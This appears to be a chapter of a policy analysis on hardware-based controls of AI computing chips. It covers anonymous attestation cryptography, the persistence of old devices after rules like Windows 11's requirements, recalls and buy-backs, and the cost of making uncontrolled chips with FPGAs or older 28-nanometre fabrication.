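The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, compromises by having manufacturers put the same attestation key in at least 100,000 devices. Chromium's *Security Keys*, the policy for Google's Chrome browser, sets the same minimum. Chrome's developers found three older products in which every security key had its own certificate, and made the browser withhold those certificates from websites. The policy makes an exception for employers, who can ask for certificates that identify individual security keys, and a regulator might well want the same exception.

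A batch of 100,000 hides a device less well than it seems to, because a report can also reveal other details, such as location. If the world has 10 billion devices and a report comes from a town of about 80,000 people, with 100,000 devices, then on average only one device in the town will be from an evenly distributed batch. Manufacturers usually ship a batch to a few countries, so the real number would be higher, but if the report also shows a rare firmware version, fewer devices would match.

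Larger batches improve privacy but make leaks more damaging. In a discussion of the web standard, Ackermann gives the example of a manufacturer that puts one key in ten million devices and has to revoke them all when one device leaks the key. Lindemann (2019) argues for an upper limit on batch size as well, perhaps a few million devices, because a more widely shared key is a more attractive target.

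Suppose owners extract the key from one device in a million each year. Among 10 billion devices, that is 10,000 leaked keys:

| Devices per batch | Batches with at least one leak in a year | Devices that lose their key |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 950 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 6.3 billion |

Revocation may lead some websites to reject a security key, but it could stop a device from working if the device needed the key to get its licence. In *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, Bindel, Gama and colleagues say that recalling a whole batch of consumer devices is arguably impractical. They propose a different mode that could allow recovery after someone compromises one device, without replacing the others.

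### The services that phones use

Another approach is to put a trusted organisation between the device and the verifier. The device creates a temporary key and sends it to the organisation, along with proof of its permanent identity. The organisation checks the identity and certifies the temporary key. The verifier sees only this certified key.

Android has been moving from batch keys to a system in which a Google-run server certifies a separate key for each app that uses attestation (Willden, 2023). The certificates last about 30 days, and roughly 100 million devices were using the system by April 2023. Two apps can't compare certificates to discover that they are on the same phone, and one leaked key does not affect other phones. Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* describes a similar method used by Apple, with a fresh certificate for each account. Its certifying server receives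 only a public key and a fingerprint of the registration data, and keeps neither.

The owner has to trust the certifying organisation. Bindel and colleagues point out that a certifier that sees the permanent identity can follow a user across websites. If it shares its records with the verifier, or a hacker publishes them, the user loses anonymity, even for past reports. Many people may trust Google or Apple with these records, but they would have less reason to trust a certifier and a verifier that both answered to the same government.

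### One anonymous attestation, step by step

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a method that does not depend on such trust. It gives each chip its own secret and a certificate for that secret, and lets the chip prove that it has the certificate without showing it. The designers of the trusted platform module adopted the method.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) sets out the mathematics. In the simplified version below, the issuer has published the numbers *n*, *R*, *S* and *Z*. The number *n* is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *n*.

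1. **Joining.** The chip picks a secret number *f*, disguises it with a random number, and sends the result to the issuer. It also proves with its permanent key that it is genuine.
2. The issuer checks the permanent key and returns a certificate for the disguised secret. The chip now has numbers *A*, *e* and *v* that satisfy **Aᵉ × Rᶠ × Sᵛ = Z**. Finding such numbers requires taking a root that nobody knows how to compute without the two primes.
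3. **Signing.** When a verifier asks for proof, the chip picks a new random number *r* and computes *B = A × S⁻ʳ* and *w = v + er*. These also satisfy the equation, because the two changes cancel out: **Bᵉ × Rᶠ × Sʷ = Z**.
4. The chip sends *B*, which looks like a new random number each time. It keeps *e*, *f* and *w* secret, but proves that it knows values that fit the equation.
5. The chip also sends a pseudonym, *N = ζᶠ*, and proves that it contains the same *f*. The number ζ (zeta) is called the base.
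6. The verifier checks the proofs and compares the pseudonym with those that known stolen secrets would produce.

The proofs in steps 4 and 5 are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a chip must prove that it holds a number *x* such that 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, without revealing that *x* is 7.

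The chip picks a random number, say 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3. The chip computes 5 − 3 × 7 = −16 and sends 6, which is equivalent because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The verifier calculates 2⁶ × 13³, gets the same remainder of 9, and accepts. The random 5 masks the secret 7 in the reply. A chip without *x* could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, and real systems use numbers so large that a guess would almost never work.

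| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Which chip joined, and when | The secret *f*, or which reports the chip later signs |
| Verifier | That a chip with a valid certificate signed the report, and its pseudonym | The chip's permanent identity |
| Issuer and verifier together | The same facts | Which joining chip signed which report, if their bases differ |

With the key sizes that Camenisch suggests, a report is between one and two kilobytes. The security module performs only the calculations that prevent forgery, while the rest of the computer handles the ones that protect privacy. The owner could therefore, in principle, use privacy software that outsiders had inspected. But if that software is malicious, it can undo the anonymity by adding an identifier to every message.

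The mathematics also needs checking. *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen) reports a flaw in the original scheme that let someone break its privacy just by observing messages, and provides a correction.

Direct anonymous attestation has had mixed success. Intel used a version of it for SGX, but closed that attestation service in 2025 after moving to ordinary certificates. The web authentication standard, WebAuthn, allowed the method in its first version and dropped it from the second. The third version, which became official in August 2026 according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026), does not restore it. Companies have generally preferred to run a certifying server, which is simpler and leaves them in control.

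### Tokens that work once

Privacy Pass, which became an internet standard in 2024, uses simpler mathematics. Researchers developed it so that people who had proved they were human would not have to keep solving visual puzzles on websites. It relies on blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it.

To get a token, the device generates a random value, computes its fingerprint *h*, and multiplies *h* by a random mask. The issuer signs the product. RSA signatures let the device then divide out the mask and keep a valid signature on *h*. When the device later spends the token, the issuer can check the signature but can't match the token to anything it signed. One common type of token is 354 bytes. Apple has used a version since 2022 to let its devices skip CAPTCHAs on some websites.

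A licensing body could use the same method. Each device would identify itself once a year, collect 52 tokens, and spend one a week to renew its licence anonymously. To prevent reuse, the servers would have to store every spent token. At 32 bytes each, a year's tokens for 10 billion devices would take up about 17 terabytes, which is trivial for a system of that size.

However, the regulator could not cancel one device's tokens, because it would not know which tokens belonged to that device, so a diverted device could keep renewing for up to a year. Owners could also sell their tokens, and a hidden project might collect them from unused PCs. Tying each token to a secret in the chip would make selling harder, but would bring back most of the complexity of direct anonymous attestation.

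Buterin's weekly broadcast signature would give owners more privacy than any of these methods, because the device only receives data. But nobody could use the signature to cut off a single device.

### What a pseudonym can recover

Any method that hides a device's identity also hides it from people looking for stolen keys and secret clusters. Direct anonymous attestation lets the verifier recover some of this information because a chip always produces the same pseudonym for the same base ζ.

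| Choice of base | What the verifier can link | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random for each report | Nothing | Reject secrets that someone has extracted and published |
| New for each verifier every day | One device's reports on the same day | Limit the number of checks per day |
| Fixed for each verifier | All of a device's reports to that verifier | Block a device it distrusts |
| The same for all verifiers | All of a device's reports to anyone | Everything a serial number would allow |

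Chen, in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, describes linking as something users can choose to allow. Camenisch treats it as a matter of the verifier's policy. Under a compulsory scheme, the regulator would presumably decide whether to allow linking.

A daily base works well against copied keys. Suppose someone extracts one chip's secret and copies it into 1,000 altered gaming cards, each of which has to pass a check every day. With random bases, the verifier would receive 1,000 valid reports with no sign of copying, but a daily base would give them all the same pseudonym. If the verifier accepted at most three reports a day from each pseudonym, a hidden project with 2,000 cards would need 667 stolen secrets.

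In 2018, the researchers who discovered the Foreshadow attack on SGX warned that a single stolen key might undermine trust in all SGX reports, because those reports could be anonymous.

But a daily base does not reveal that someone has joined 1,000 genuine cards into a cluster. The cards produce 1,000 different pseudonyms, just as they would if they belonged to 1,000 unrelated players. To detect the cluster, the regulator would need to know that the cards shared an internet address, an owner or a pattern of activity, and a good privacy system hides all of these. This conflict between privacy and enforcement is serious because such clusters are the main reason for controlling gaming cards.

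Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices could pool their records and prove that a model's training stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact number of operations. This would suit a company that had declared a training run and wanted to show the run was legal, but the owner of a hidden cluster would not volunteer that the devices were working together.

Revoking one device is also difficult. The original method can reject only secrets that somebody has found, so it cannot revoke a stolen laptop whose secret is still inside. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) extends the method by letting a verifier list a suspicious report, which each device must then prove it did not sign. The work grows with the length of the list. If a regulator revoked one in 100,000 of 10 billion devices, the list would have 100,000 entries. At one millisecond and 100 bytes per entry, each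 check would take 100 seconds and send 10 megabytes. A phone could manage that once a week, but a microcontroller could not.

Companies have found simpler compromises. Apple's DeviceCheck service lets each app developer store two bits of information about a phone, which can record, for example, that the phone has already been used for a free trial. The bits remain after the owner erases the phone, and the developer never learns the phone's identity, but Apple does. Engineers have also been drafting a standard for anonymous credentials that a device can show only a fixed number of times, which would replace many tokens with one file.

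Anonymity also causes problems for honest owners. If a regulator wrongly blocks a pseudonym, its owner must identify the device to appeal, and so loses that anonymity.

### Anonymous proof of age

Governments' growing interest in online age checks has given companies a reason to make zero-knowledge proofs practical on phones. A digital driving licence contains a name, an address and a date of birth, all covered by one government signature. A zero-knowledge proof lets the phone show that a valid licence gives an age over 18 without revealing anything else, including the signature, which would otherwise identify the licence.

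Older anonymous credentials needed special signatures that governments did not issue and phones' security chips did not support. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google published a method in 2024 that works with ordinary signatures. Proving that a signature is valid takes about 60 milliseconds, and a complete proof for a standard digital identity document takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone. The proofs are a few hundred kilobytes long. Google added the method to its Wallet app and released the code in July 2025.

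Crescent, from researchers at Microsoft, produces much smaller proofs in tens of milliseconds, after a slower calculation that the phone performs once for each credential. It depends on public numbers generated from secret random values. Anyone who kept those values instead of destroying them could forge proofs, so the system has one more shared secret that could compromise every device.

The same techniques should work for chips, since a factory certificate is also a signed document. A phone or PC could therefore prove that it was genuine, had a licence, and ran firmware from an approved list, without revealing which version. At 300 kilobytes each, weekly proofs from 10 billion devices would amount to about 40 gigabits a second, which large internet companies could easily handle. But a microcontroller with two kilobytes of memory could not store a proof that size.

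### Location and computation are harder to hide

A location check has to reveal something about where a device is, though Scher and Thiergart note that it might reveal only the general area. This is harmless for a data centre, but phones move with their owners. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A regulator that received each phone's location daily under a fixed pseudonym could soon identify many of the owners.

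Changing the pseudonym before each check would make a device's checks harder to link, but the timing servers would still receive its internet address. A relay could hide the address but, like a VPN, could also make a compliant device fail the check.

A zero-knowledge proof can in theory cover any computation, so a chip could prove that it had followed a rule without revealing the program or the data, but generating such a proof can be extremely slow. Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving that a neural network was trained correctly, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image model with 10 million parameters. A gaming graphics card performs such a step in a fraction of a second. The finished proof was only 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, so the device generating the proof does nearly all the work.

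Even with faster proofs, it would still be difficult to describe what an ordinary PC does. A regulator could also learn a great deal about a computer's owner by asking enough yes-or-no questions about which programs it has run.

| What the device has to prove | Can it stay anonymous? | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a genuine chip | Yes | Its internet address, unless it uses a relay |
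| It has a valid licence | Yes | Nothing, if the licence is a broadcast signature |
| It has not exceeded a number of checks | Mostly | Which reports in the same period came from one device |
| It is in a permitted place | Only for occasional, approximate checks | A pattern of movement that can identify the owner |
| It has not run a forbidden computation | Only for narrow questions, at great cost | The answers |

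### Anonymous checks can still exclude people

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device. It would not have given websites a permanent device identifier, but Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers opposed it, mainly because websites could use it to turn away people with unusual browsers or operating systems. The engineers had suggested withholding the statement at random from a small share of visits, so that websites could not require it. Google dropped the proposal that November in favour of a narrower one for media inside Android apps.

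A similar dispute continues over phones. Many banking apps use Google's Play Integrity service to reject devices that run an operating system Google has not certified. The developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, complain that the service has rejected their system while accepting phones that had gone years without security updates. GrapheneOS users object to being locked out, which better anonymity would not fix.

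The same is true of a universal control. A government could require every phone to prove that it had only approved messaging apps, and refuse a licence to any phone that failed. Even if a perfect zero-knowledge proof kept officials from learning who had wanted a forbidden app, nobody could use such an app.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be abused. Their main safeguard, requiring several major states to approve every rule, would not stop a rule that all of those states wanted.

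## What would happen to the devices already in use?

A universal control would apply only to new processors, so at first it would cover almost none of those in use. People would keep using the billions they already owned until these broke or became too slow. How soon the control made a difference would depend mostly on how long devices last.

### Working lives

Good data on how long devices stay in use are scarce, because manufacturers record sales but hardly anyone records scrapping. People typically replace a phone after three or four years, though many old phones go to a second owner. Companies often replace PCs after four or five years, and households keep them longer. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of a server over six years in their accounts, but a server can work for longer. Industrial controllers often run for 15 to 20 years, because replacing one can mean stopping a production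 line.

For graphics cards, the best evidence comes from a monthly survey of players on Steam, the PC games shop. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) reports that the most common card in October 2026 was the RTX 3060, which Nvidia had launched with a mining limiter more than five years earlier. High component prices had made players reluctant to upgrade. In November the newer RTX 5070 overtook it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

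A simple model assumes that a device is equally likely to retire in any year, whatever its age. The share of the old stock still in use after *t* years, if the average life is *L* years, is then:

**share remaining = e^(−t ÷ L)**

If devices last eight years on average, about 12% of those still in use go out of use each year, and 29% of the original devices remain after ten years. The average lifespans in the table are rough assumptions based on the evidence above.

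| Device | Assumed average life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4 years | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Server or accelerator | 6 years | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| PC or graphics card | 8 years | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| Industrial controller | 20 years | 78% | 61% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on assuming a constant rate. If every PC lasted exactly eight years and people had bought them at a steady pace, half would be gone after four years and all after eight. Real devices fall between these two patterns, since few fail at first and people keep some for decades.

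For a regulator worried about hidden training, the number of uncontrolled devices left matters more than the percentage. If people buy 30 million graphics cards a year and keep them for eight years on average, about 240 million are in use at any time. Ten years after the rule began, 69 million uncontrolled cards would remain. The hidden project in the earlier cost example needed 2,000 top gaming cards, which are about as fast in total as 8,000 average ones. In this model, the old stock would take more than 80 years to shrink to 8,000 cards. The formula isn't reliable that far ahead, but a project that needs so few cards could clearly find them long after most people had switched to controlled ones.

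### Controls would make old devices last longer

Owners scrap a device when a repair would cost more than the device is worth. If every new card had a control, older cards without one would be worth more, so owners would repair and resell cards they would otherwise have scrapped. If this raised the average life from 8 years to 12, 43% of the older cards would remain after ten years instead of 29%.

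The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the same effect in cars in 1982. Stricter emissions limits made new cars more expensive, so people kept their old, dirtier cars for longer, and pollution could rise for a while. Nvidia's mining limiter had a similar effect on a small scale, as sellers of used graphics cards began advertising the ones without it. But the premium for an uncontrolled card would be limited, because nobody would pay more for an old card than it would cost to buy a new one and disable its control.

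People might also stock up before the rule began. The end of support for Windows 10 in October 2025 shows how strongly a deadline can affect purchases. CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's finding that worldwide PC shipments rose by 8.2% in the quarter before the deadline, mainly because people were replacing Windows 10 machines. A year later, Microsoft's sales of Windows to PC makers were down 27%. The Windows deadline encouraged people to buy newer machines, but a deadline for hardware controls would give anyone who disliked them a reason to buy an older type while it was still on sale.

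### The PCs that Windows 11 left behind

Microsoft faced much the same problem when it released Windows 11 in October 2021. Jacobs's *Windows 11 hits 72% share as Windows 10 fades* explains that the new system requires version 2.0 of the trusted platform module, secure boot and a fairly recent processor. Many PCs from 2016 and 2017 have a suitable module but don't meet the processor requirement. Clubic's *Encore sur Windows 10* reports that the hardware requirements were unchanged after the release of the 2026 edition of Windows 11.

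Nobody has an exact count of the PCs that this excluded. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share* says only that there were millions and that they still worked. The research firm Canalys estimated 240 million in 2023, and Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, put the number at about 500 million in late 2025. Microsoft has said that over 1.4 billion devices run Windows, according to TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10*, so these estimates range from about a sixth to about a third of all Windows devices.

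Microsoft's one strong means of pressure was to stop fixing security flaws in Windows 10. It ended ordinary support on 14 October 2025, but offered households another year of fixes. In June 2026 it added a second year, to 12 October 2027, by quietly changing its documentation, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026) reports. The fixes are free to anyone who backs up their settings to a Microsoft account, and otherwise cost $30 for up to ten PCs. Microsoft told Windows Latest that the extension would give people more time to move to a new PC (*Windows 10 support quietly extended until Oct 2027*, 2026). Businesses can pay for up to three years of fixes, and ServerNews' *ESU на носу* reports that the price per PC doubles from $61 to $122 in the second year.

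Figures for how many PCs still run Windows 10 vary by source. StatCounter estimates the share from visits to more than a million websites, and Steam surveys only players who agree to take part. *One in six Windows PCs still runs Windows 10* (TechSpot, 2026) and *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) both report the lowest figure, which comes from Lansweeper, a company that tracks organisations' computers.

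| Count | Date | Share on Windows 10 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatCounter | September 2025 | 43.78% | CNews |
| StatCounter | About March 2026 | 26.27% | Jacobs |
| StatCounter | September 2026 | 27.77% | CNews |
| Lansweeper | July 2026 | 16.9% | Hale |
| Steam | November 2026 | 20.28% | IT之家 |

If there are 1.4 billion Windows devices, the 2026 figures from StatCounter and Lansweeper imply that between about 240 million and 390 million still ran Windows 10. Not all of these are PCs that Microsoft excluded, because some owners could upgrade but haven't. The range also leaves out PCs that fail the tests but on which owners have installed Windows 11 using altered installation files.

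StatCounter's figures show no lasting drop in Windows 10's share immediately after support ended. The share was still about 44.6% in December 2025, according to TweakTown, then fell to 26% by about March 2026 and barely changed over the next six months. Much of that drop probably came from people installing Windows 11 on PCs that already qualified, which retired no hardware. Lansweeper's view, reported by ServerNews, is that for most of the remaining machines, paying for updates is cheaper or easier than replacing the equipment they are tied to. If so, the retirement rate falls as the machines that are easy to replace disappear, and the simple model underestimates how many old devices remain in later years.

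The decline has also been uneven. According to StatCounter, Windows 10 had a 54% share in Russia in September 2026, twice the world average. A control that depended on old machines disappearing would therefore take effect much later in some countries than in others.

A regulator would probably have more trouble getting people to replace old devices than Microsoft has had with Windows 11. An unsupported PC becomes more dangerous to its owner every month, and Hale reports that the average Windows 10 device has about three times as many known security flaws as the average Windows 11 device. An old graphics card, by contrast, loses nothing when new cards start to require a licence. Even with this much stronger pressure on owners, and a commercial interest in selling new copies of Windows, Microsoft postponed the deadline for households twice.

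### Adding a control by update

Some old devices already contain most of the parts that a control needs. When Microsoft announced the requirements for Windows 11, several motherboard makers issued firmware that switched on a trusted platform module already built into the processor. A regulator could ask for something similar, and Petrie's 2024 design would use a firmware update to add a licence check to existing accelerators.

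Updating old machines takes a long time even when their owners want the update. In November 2026, five months after the first Secure Boot certificate expired, Microsoft was still working out which PCs could receive replacement certificates automatically, as @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reports.

An owner who does not want a licence check can refuse the update that adds it. Games may eventually require a newer driver, and the maker could bundle the check with it, but training programs will still work with the old driver. Many cheap microcontrollers cannot receive updates. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that for accelerators without built-in security, equipment outside the chip might do some of the checking, for example by measuring power use and network traffic. This is plausible in a guarded data centre, but for old gaming PCs it would require a sealed meter in each owner's home.

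### Registering and recalling old chips

For data centres, Aarne and Petrie propose starting with a census of existing AI chips, based on manufacturers' sales records and any government registers. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of sites to check that the registered owners still had the chips and had not built unregistered clusters with them. Governments would recall some of the chips and fit them with the FlexHEG enclosure and processor. Aarne and Petrie would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, since keeping a list is cheap and would make it much easier to add stricter rules later.

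They expect high coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, and export rules already require them to keep records. Locating the chips is likely to be harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI could trace the owners of about three-quarters of the world's AI chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of them. Epoch was looking only for large sites and had no power to demand answers, so a government census should do much better. Governments could still hide some of their own chips or press companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie think the unregistered chips could be few enough to matter no more than the computing power available from consumer chips.

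Aarne and Petrie consider a recall of consumer cards impractical. There would be no list of owners to contact, because shops do not usually record who buys a card and many cards have since changed owners.

Samsung's 2016 recall of the Galaxy Note 7, whose battery could catch fire, was a very successful consumer recall. Samsung offered a refund or another phone, American networks sent out an update that stopped the phone charging, and networks in New Zealand refused it service. Samsung said it got back 96% of about three million phones. If a recall of 240 million graphics cards did as well, 9.6 million would remain, with the combined speed of about 480,000 H100s, more than the largest data centres had in 2025. An ordinary recall would do far worse, because owners have no reason to return a graphics card that works perfectly.

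### Buying them back

A government could pay people to hand in old cards. At $250 each, buying all 240 million would cost $60 billion. Buying only the fastest tenth, at $1,000 each, would cost $24 billion and remove the cards most useful for training.

The government would find it hard to set a price for buying back cards. If it offered less than the second-hand price, people would hand in broken and slow cards and keep or sell the good ones. If it offered more, dealers would import old cards to sell to the government. A hidden project that needed 2,000 cards could also outbid the government, since at $3,000 each they would cost only $6 million.

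Governments have run buy-backs on a smaller scale. In 2009, the United States spent almost $3 billion on about 680,000 old cars and required dealers to destroy the engines. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi found that most of the extra new-car sales would have happened within a year anyway. A buy-back of graphics cards would have the same weakness, because it would pay for many cards that their owners would soon have scrapped.

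### Refusing service to old devices

The remaining option is to make old devices less useful by denying them access to networks, app stores or online games. Broadcasters did something like this when they switched off analogue television. In 1997, the US Congress set a target of switching off by the end of 2006, with exceptions for areas where too few homes could receive digital signals. It later fixed the date at 17 February 2009, then postponed it to 12 June after the fund to help viewers ran short. Each household could claim two $40 coupons for boxes that let an old television receive the new signals, and Congress set aside more than $2 billion for the programme. A few days before the switch-off, the ratings company Nielsen estimated that 2.8 million households, 2.5% of the total, were not ready.

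The US switch-off of analog television took 12 years from when the government set its first target date, even though a cheap converter box could keep an old television working. The government could pay for the switch-off because it sold some of the vacated radio frequencies for about $19 billion. A hardware control on computing devices would not free up anything comparable to sell.

Switching off the broadcast signal was enough to end the normal use of analogue televisions, but a graphics card can compute without a network connection. Old cards in one building could be linked by local cables to train a model. An old card connected to the internet would usually be inside a PC whose main processor might be new and fully compliant. To exclude the card, an internet provider would have to check every component of every computer, including computers behind home routers.

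Refusing service would work better against a volunteer network spread over thousands of homes, because its members need the internet to exchange updates. It would also cut off people who could not afford a new phone or PC. A regulator would have to protect emergency calls, medical equipment and older cars. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in 2022, after three years' notice, some older cars lost the ability to call for help automatically after a crash.

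### A small share can still be a lot of computing power

The devices already in use look less important each year because AI computing is growing rapidly. On the earlier assumptions, the 240 million graphics cards in use today have the combined speed of 12 million H100s, while the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 equal about 20 million. After five years, 54% of the cards would remain, equal to 6.4 million H100s. If the total computing power of accelerators doubled every nine months over those five years, it would grow about 100-fold, and the remaining cards would add only 0.3% to it.

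This is reassuring if the danger comes from having more computing power than everyone else, as Aarne and Petrie mostly believe. It is less reassuring if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, because the size of the total is then irrelevant, and 6.4 million H100s have about 20 times the computing power of the largest data centre in 2025.

Better algorithms would also make the old cards more capable. Retirement removes about 12% of the cards each year, but if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the remaining cards could train about 2.6 times as many models of that capability as the year before, provided the models fit in their memory. Retirement would cancel this out only if the average card lasted less than 11 months. Scher and colleagues' proposal to restrict research into more efficient training would stop the increase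 without interfering with anyone's old PC, if governments could enforce it.

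## Could processors be made outside the scheme?

Even if every old device disappeared, people could obtain new processors without the control. They could load a processor design into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. They could also pay a factory, perhaps in a country that had not joined the scheme, to make a published processor design without the governance block.

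How much production outside the scheme matters depends on the rule's purpose. A single slow processor is enough to run one forbidden program, but training a large AI model takes the equivalent of hundreds of H100s.

### Processors made from configurable circuits

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) contains a grid of small memory tables, each able to imitate a simple piece of logic, and switches that connect the tables. When powered on, the chip loads a configuration file that fills in the tables and sets the switches. One file might turn the chip into a radar signal processor, and another into a general-purpose processor that runs Linux. A processor made this way has no licence check unless the designer includes one.

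This flexibility makes FPGAs larger, slower and less energy-efficient than fixed chips. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compared the same circuits on an FPGA and on simulated fixed chips of the same manufacturing generation. Circuits that used only the FPGA's basic logic took up an average of 35 times as much area, took three to four times as long to pass signals through, and used about 14 times as much power while switching. Using the fixed multipliers and memory blocks in modern FPGAs narrowed the area gap to as little as 18 times. Much of the delay comes from the configurable wiring, where signals often spend two to five times as long as in the logic, according to *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025).

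*Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2014) compared complete commercial processors with FPGA versions of the same designs. The FPGA versions needed 17 to 27 times the area and were 18 to 26 times slower. This speed gap is wider than the one Kuon and Rose found, mainly because engineers had optimised the commercial chips much more heavily. In one case, a single core of Intel's Nehalem, a 2008 PC processor, had to be split across five FPGAs and ran at 520 kilohertz, thousands of times slower than the original. But a simple core can often run at 100 megahertz on a cheap modern FPGA, which is fast enough for email and encryption.

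FPGAs can even be more energy-efficient than GPUs at running a small AI model for one user. *FlightLLM* (2024) reports an FPGA system six times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's V100S, although its advantage shrank as it handled more requests at once. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports that an FPGA used 89% less energy per token (a word or part of a word) than a top gaming card. However, the FPGA used integers and the gaming card used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take more energy to process.

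FPGAs are less suited to training. According to *HyCoInfer* (2026), FlightLLM's FPGA produced each new token about as fast as Nvidia's A100, but took nearly 30 times as long to produce the first one. Before producing the first token, the chip has to process the whole prompt, which involves a lot of arithmetic on many tokens at once. Training involves the same kind of work on a much larger scale, so the delay before the first token is the better guide to how FPGAs would perform. The FPGA card still cost about $8,000, nearly half the A100's $17,000, according to *SpeedLLM* (2025).

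### Open processor designs

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Arm charges chip makers to use its instruction set, but anyone can freely use RISC-V, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. RISC-V specifies the instruction set but not the design of the processor, and many companies keep their designs secret. Others have published complete designs, ranging from tiny microcontroller cores to XiangShan, a fast processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

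A law could require future versions of these designs to include a governance block. It could not delete the copies of existing versions stored on computers around the world, and a manufacturer outside the scheme could build from those or remove the block from a newer version. But open designs also help regulators. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open roots of trust discussed earlier, both use RISC-V cores, so a ban on RISC-V would affect hardware that the controls might need.

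Some American politicians have tried to restrict RISC-V for a different reason. In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties, including Mike Gallagher and Marco Rubio, warned that China was using it to get around export controls. They wanted to require American companies to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in international standards groups. No licensing rule followed in the next year.

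Such a rule might have slowed joint work, but it could not have withdrawn the specification, which was already published. US export rules generally exempt published information, and the organisation that maintains RISC-V had moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about political interference.

### Who could manufacture them?

Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and smaller numbers usually mean newer processes. The 28-nanometre generation entered mass production in 2011. Companies that offer it include TSMC and UMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea, SMIC and Hua Hong of China, and GlobalFoundries of the United States. Many others, such as Texas Instruments, Infineon and X-FAB, run older processes. By a rough count, 20 countries, including Israel, Malaysia and Russia, have at least one commercial plant at 28 nanometres or above.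 Perhaps half of them can make 28-nanometre chips.

Frontier AI chips have a much narrower supply chain. TSMC dominates their manufacturing, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the fast memory these chips use and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest features. A 28-nanometre plant does not need those machines, and many of its products use ordinary memory.

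A designer also needs a process design kit, a set of files describing what a particular factory can make. Factories usually share these kits under confidentiality agreements. In 2020, Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater released an open kit for a 130-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries and the German institute IHP later supported open kits for other old processes.

Shared production runs reduce the cost by putting many customers' designs on one wafer. Efabless, an American company that closed in 2025, charged $9,750 for a run that supplied about 100 packaged chips. A group of hobbyists could afford to make a simple processor this way, though a 130-nanometre core might run at only 50 to 100 megahertz. For a dedicated 28-nanometre production run, the masks that print the circuits cost more than $1 million on their own.

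### Matching one H100

The comparison below uses peak speeds and these assumptions:

- **H100:** 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations or 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. As before, its price is $34,000, and TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* gives its power rating as 700 watts.
- **Current FPGA:** a card similar to AMD's Alveo V80, which costs about $9,500 and draws 190 watts. Assume that it can perform 65 trillion 8-bit integer operations or 20 trillion floating-point operations a second.
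- **28-nanometre chip for running models:** a copy of Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU). Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give its peak as 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second and its power rating as 75 watts. Assume that each costs $300 to make, including memory and a circuit board.
- **28-nanometre chip for training:** the first TPU could not train models. The second could, at about 45 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 280 watts, but used a 16-nanometre process. Assume that a 28-nanometre version has half the speed, draws the same power and costs $1,000.
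- **Design:** $50 million for either 28-nanometre chip.

| Hardware | Task | Number to match one H100 | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA card | Running models | 31 | 5.9 kilowatts | $295,000 |
| FPGA card | Training | 50 | 9.5 kilowatts | $475,000 |
| 28-nanometre chip | Running models | 22 | 1.7 kilowatts | $6,600, plus design |
| 28-nanometre chip | Training | 44 | 12 kilowatts | $44,000, plus design |

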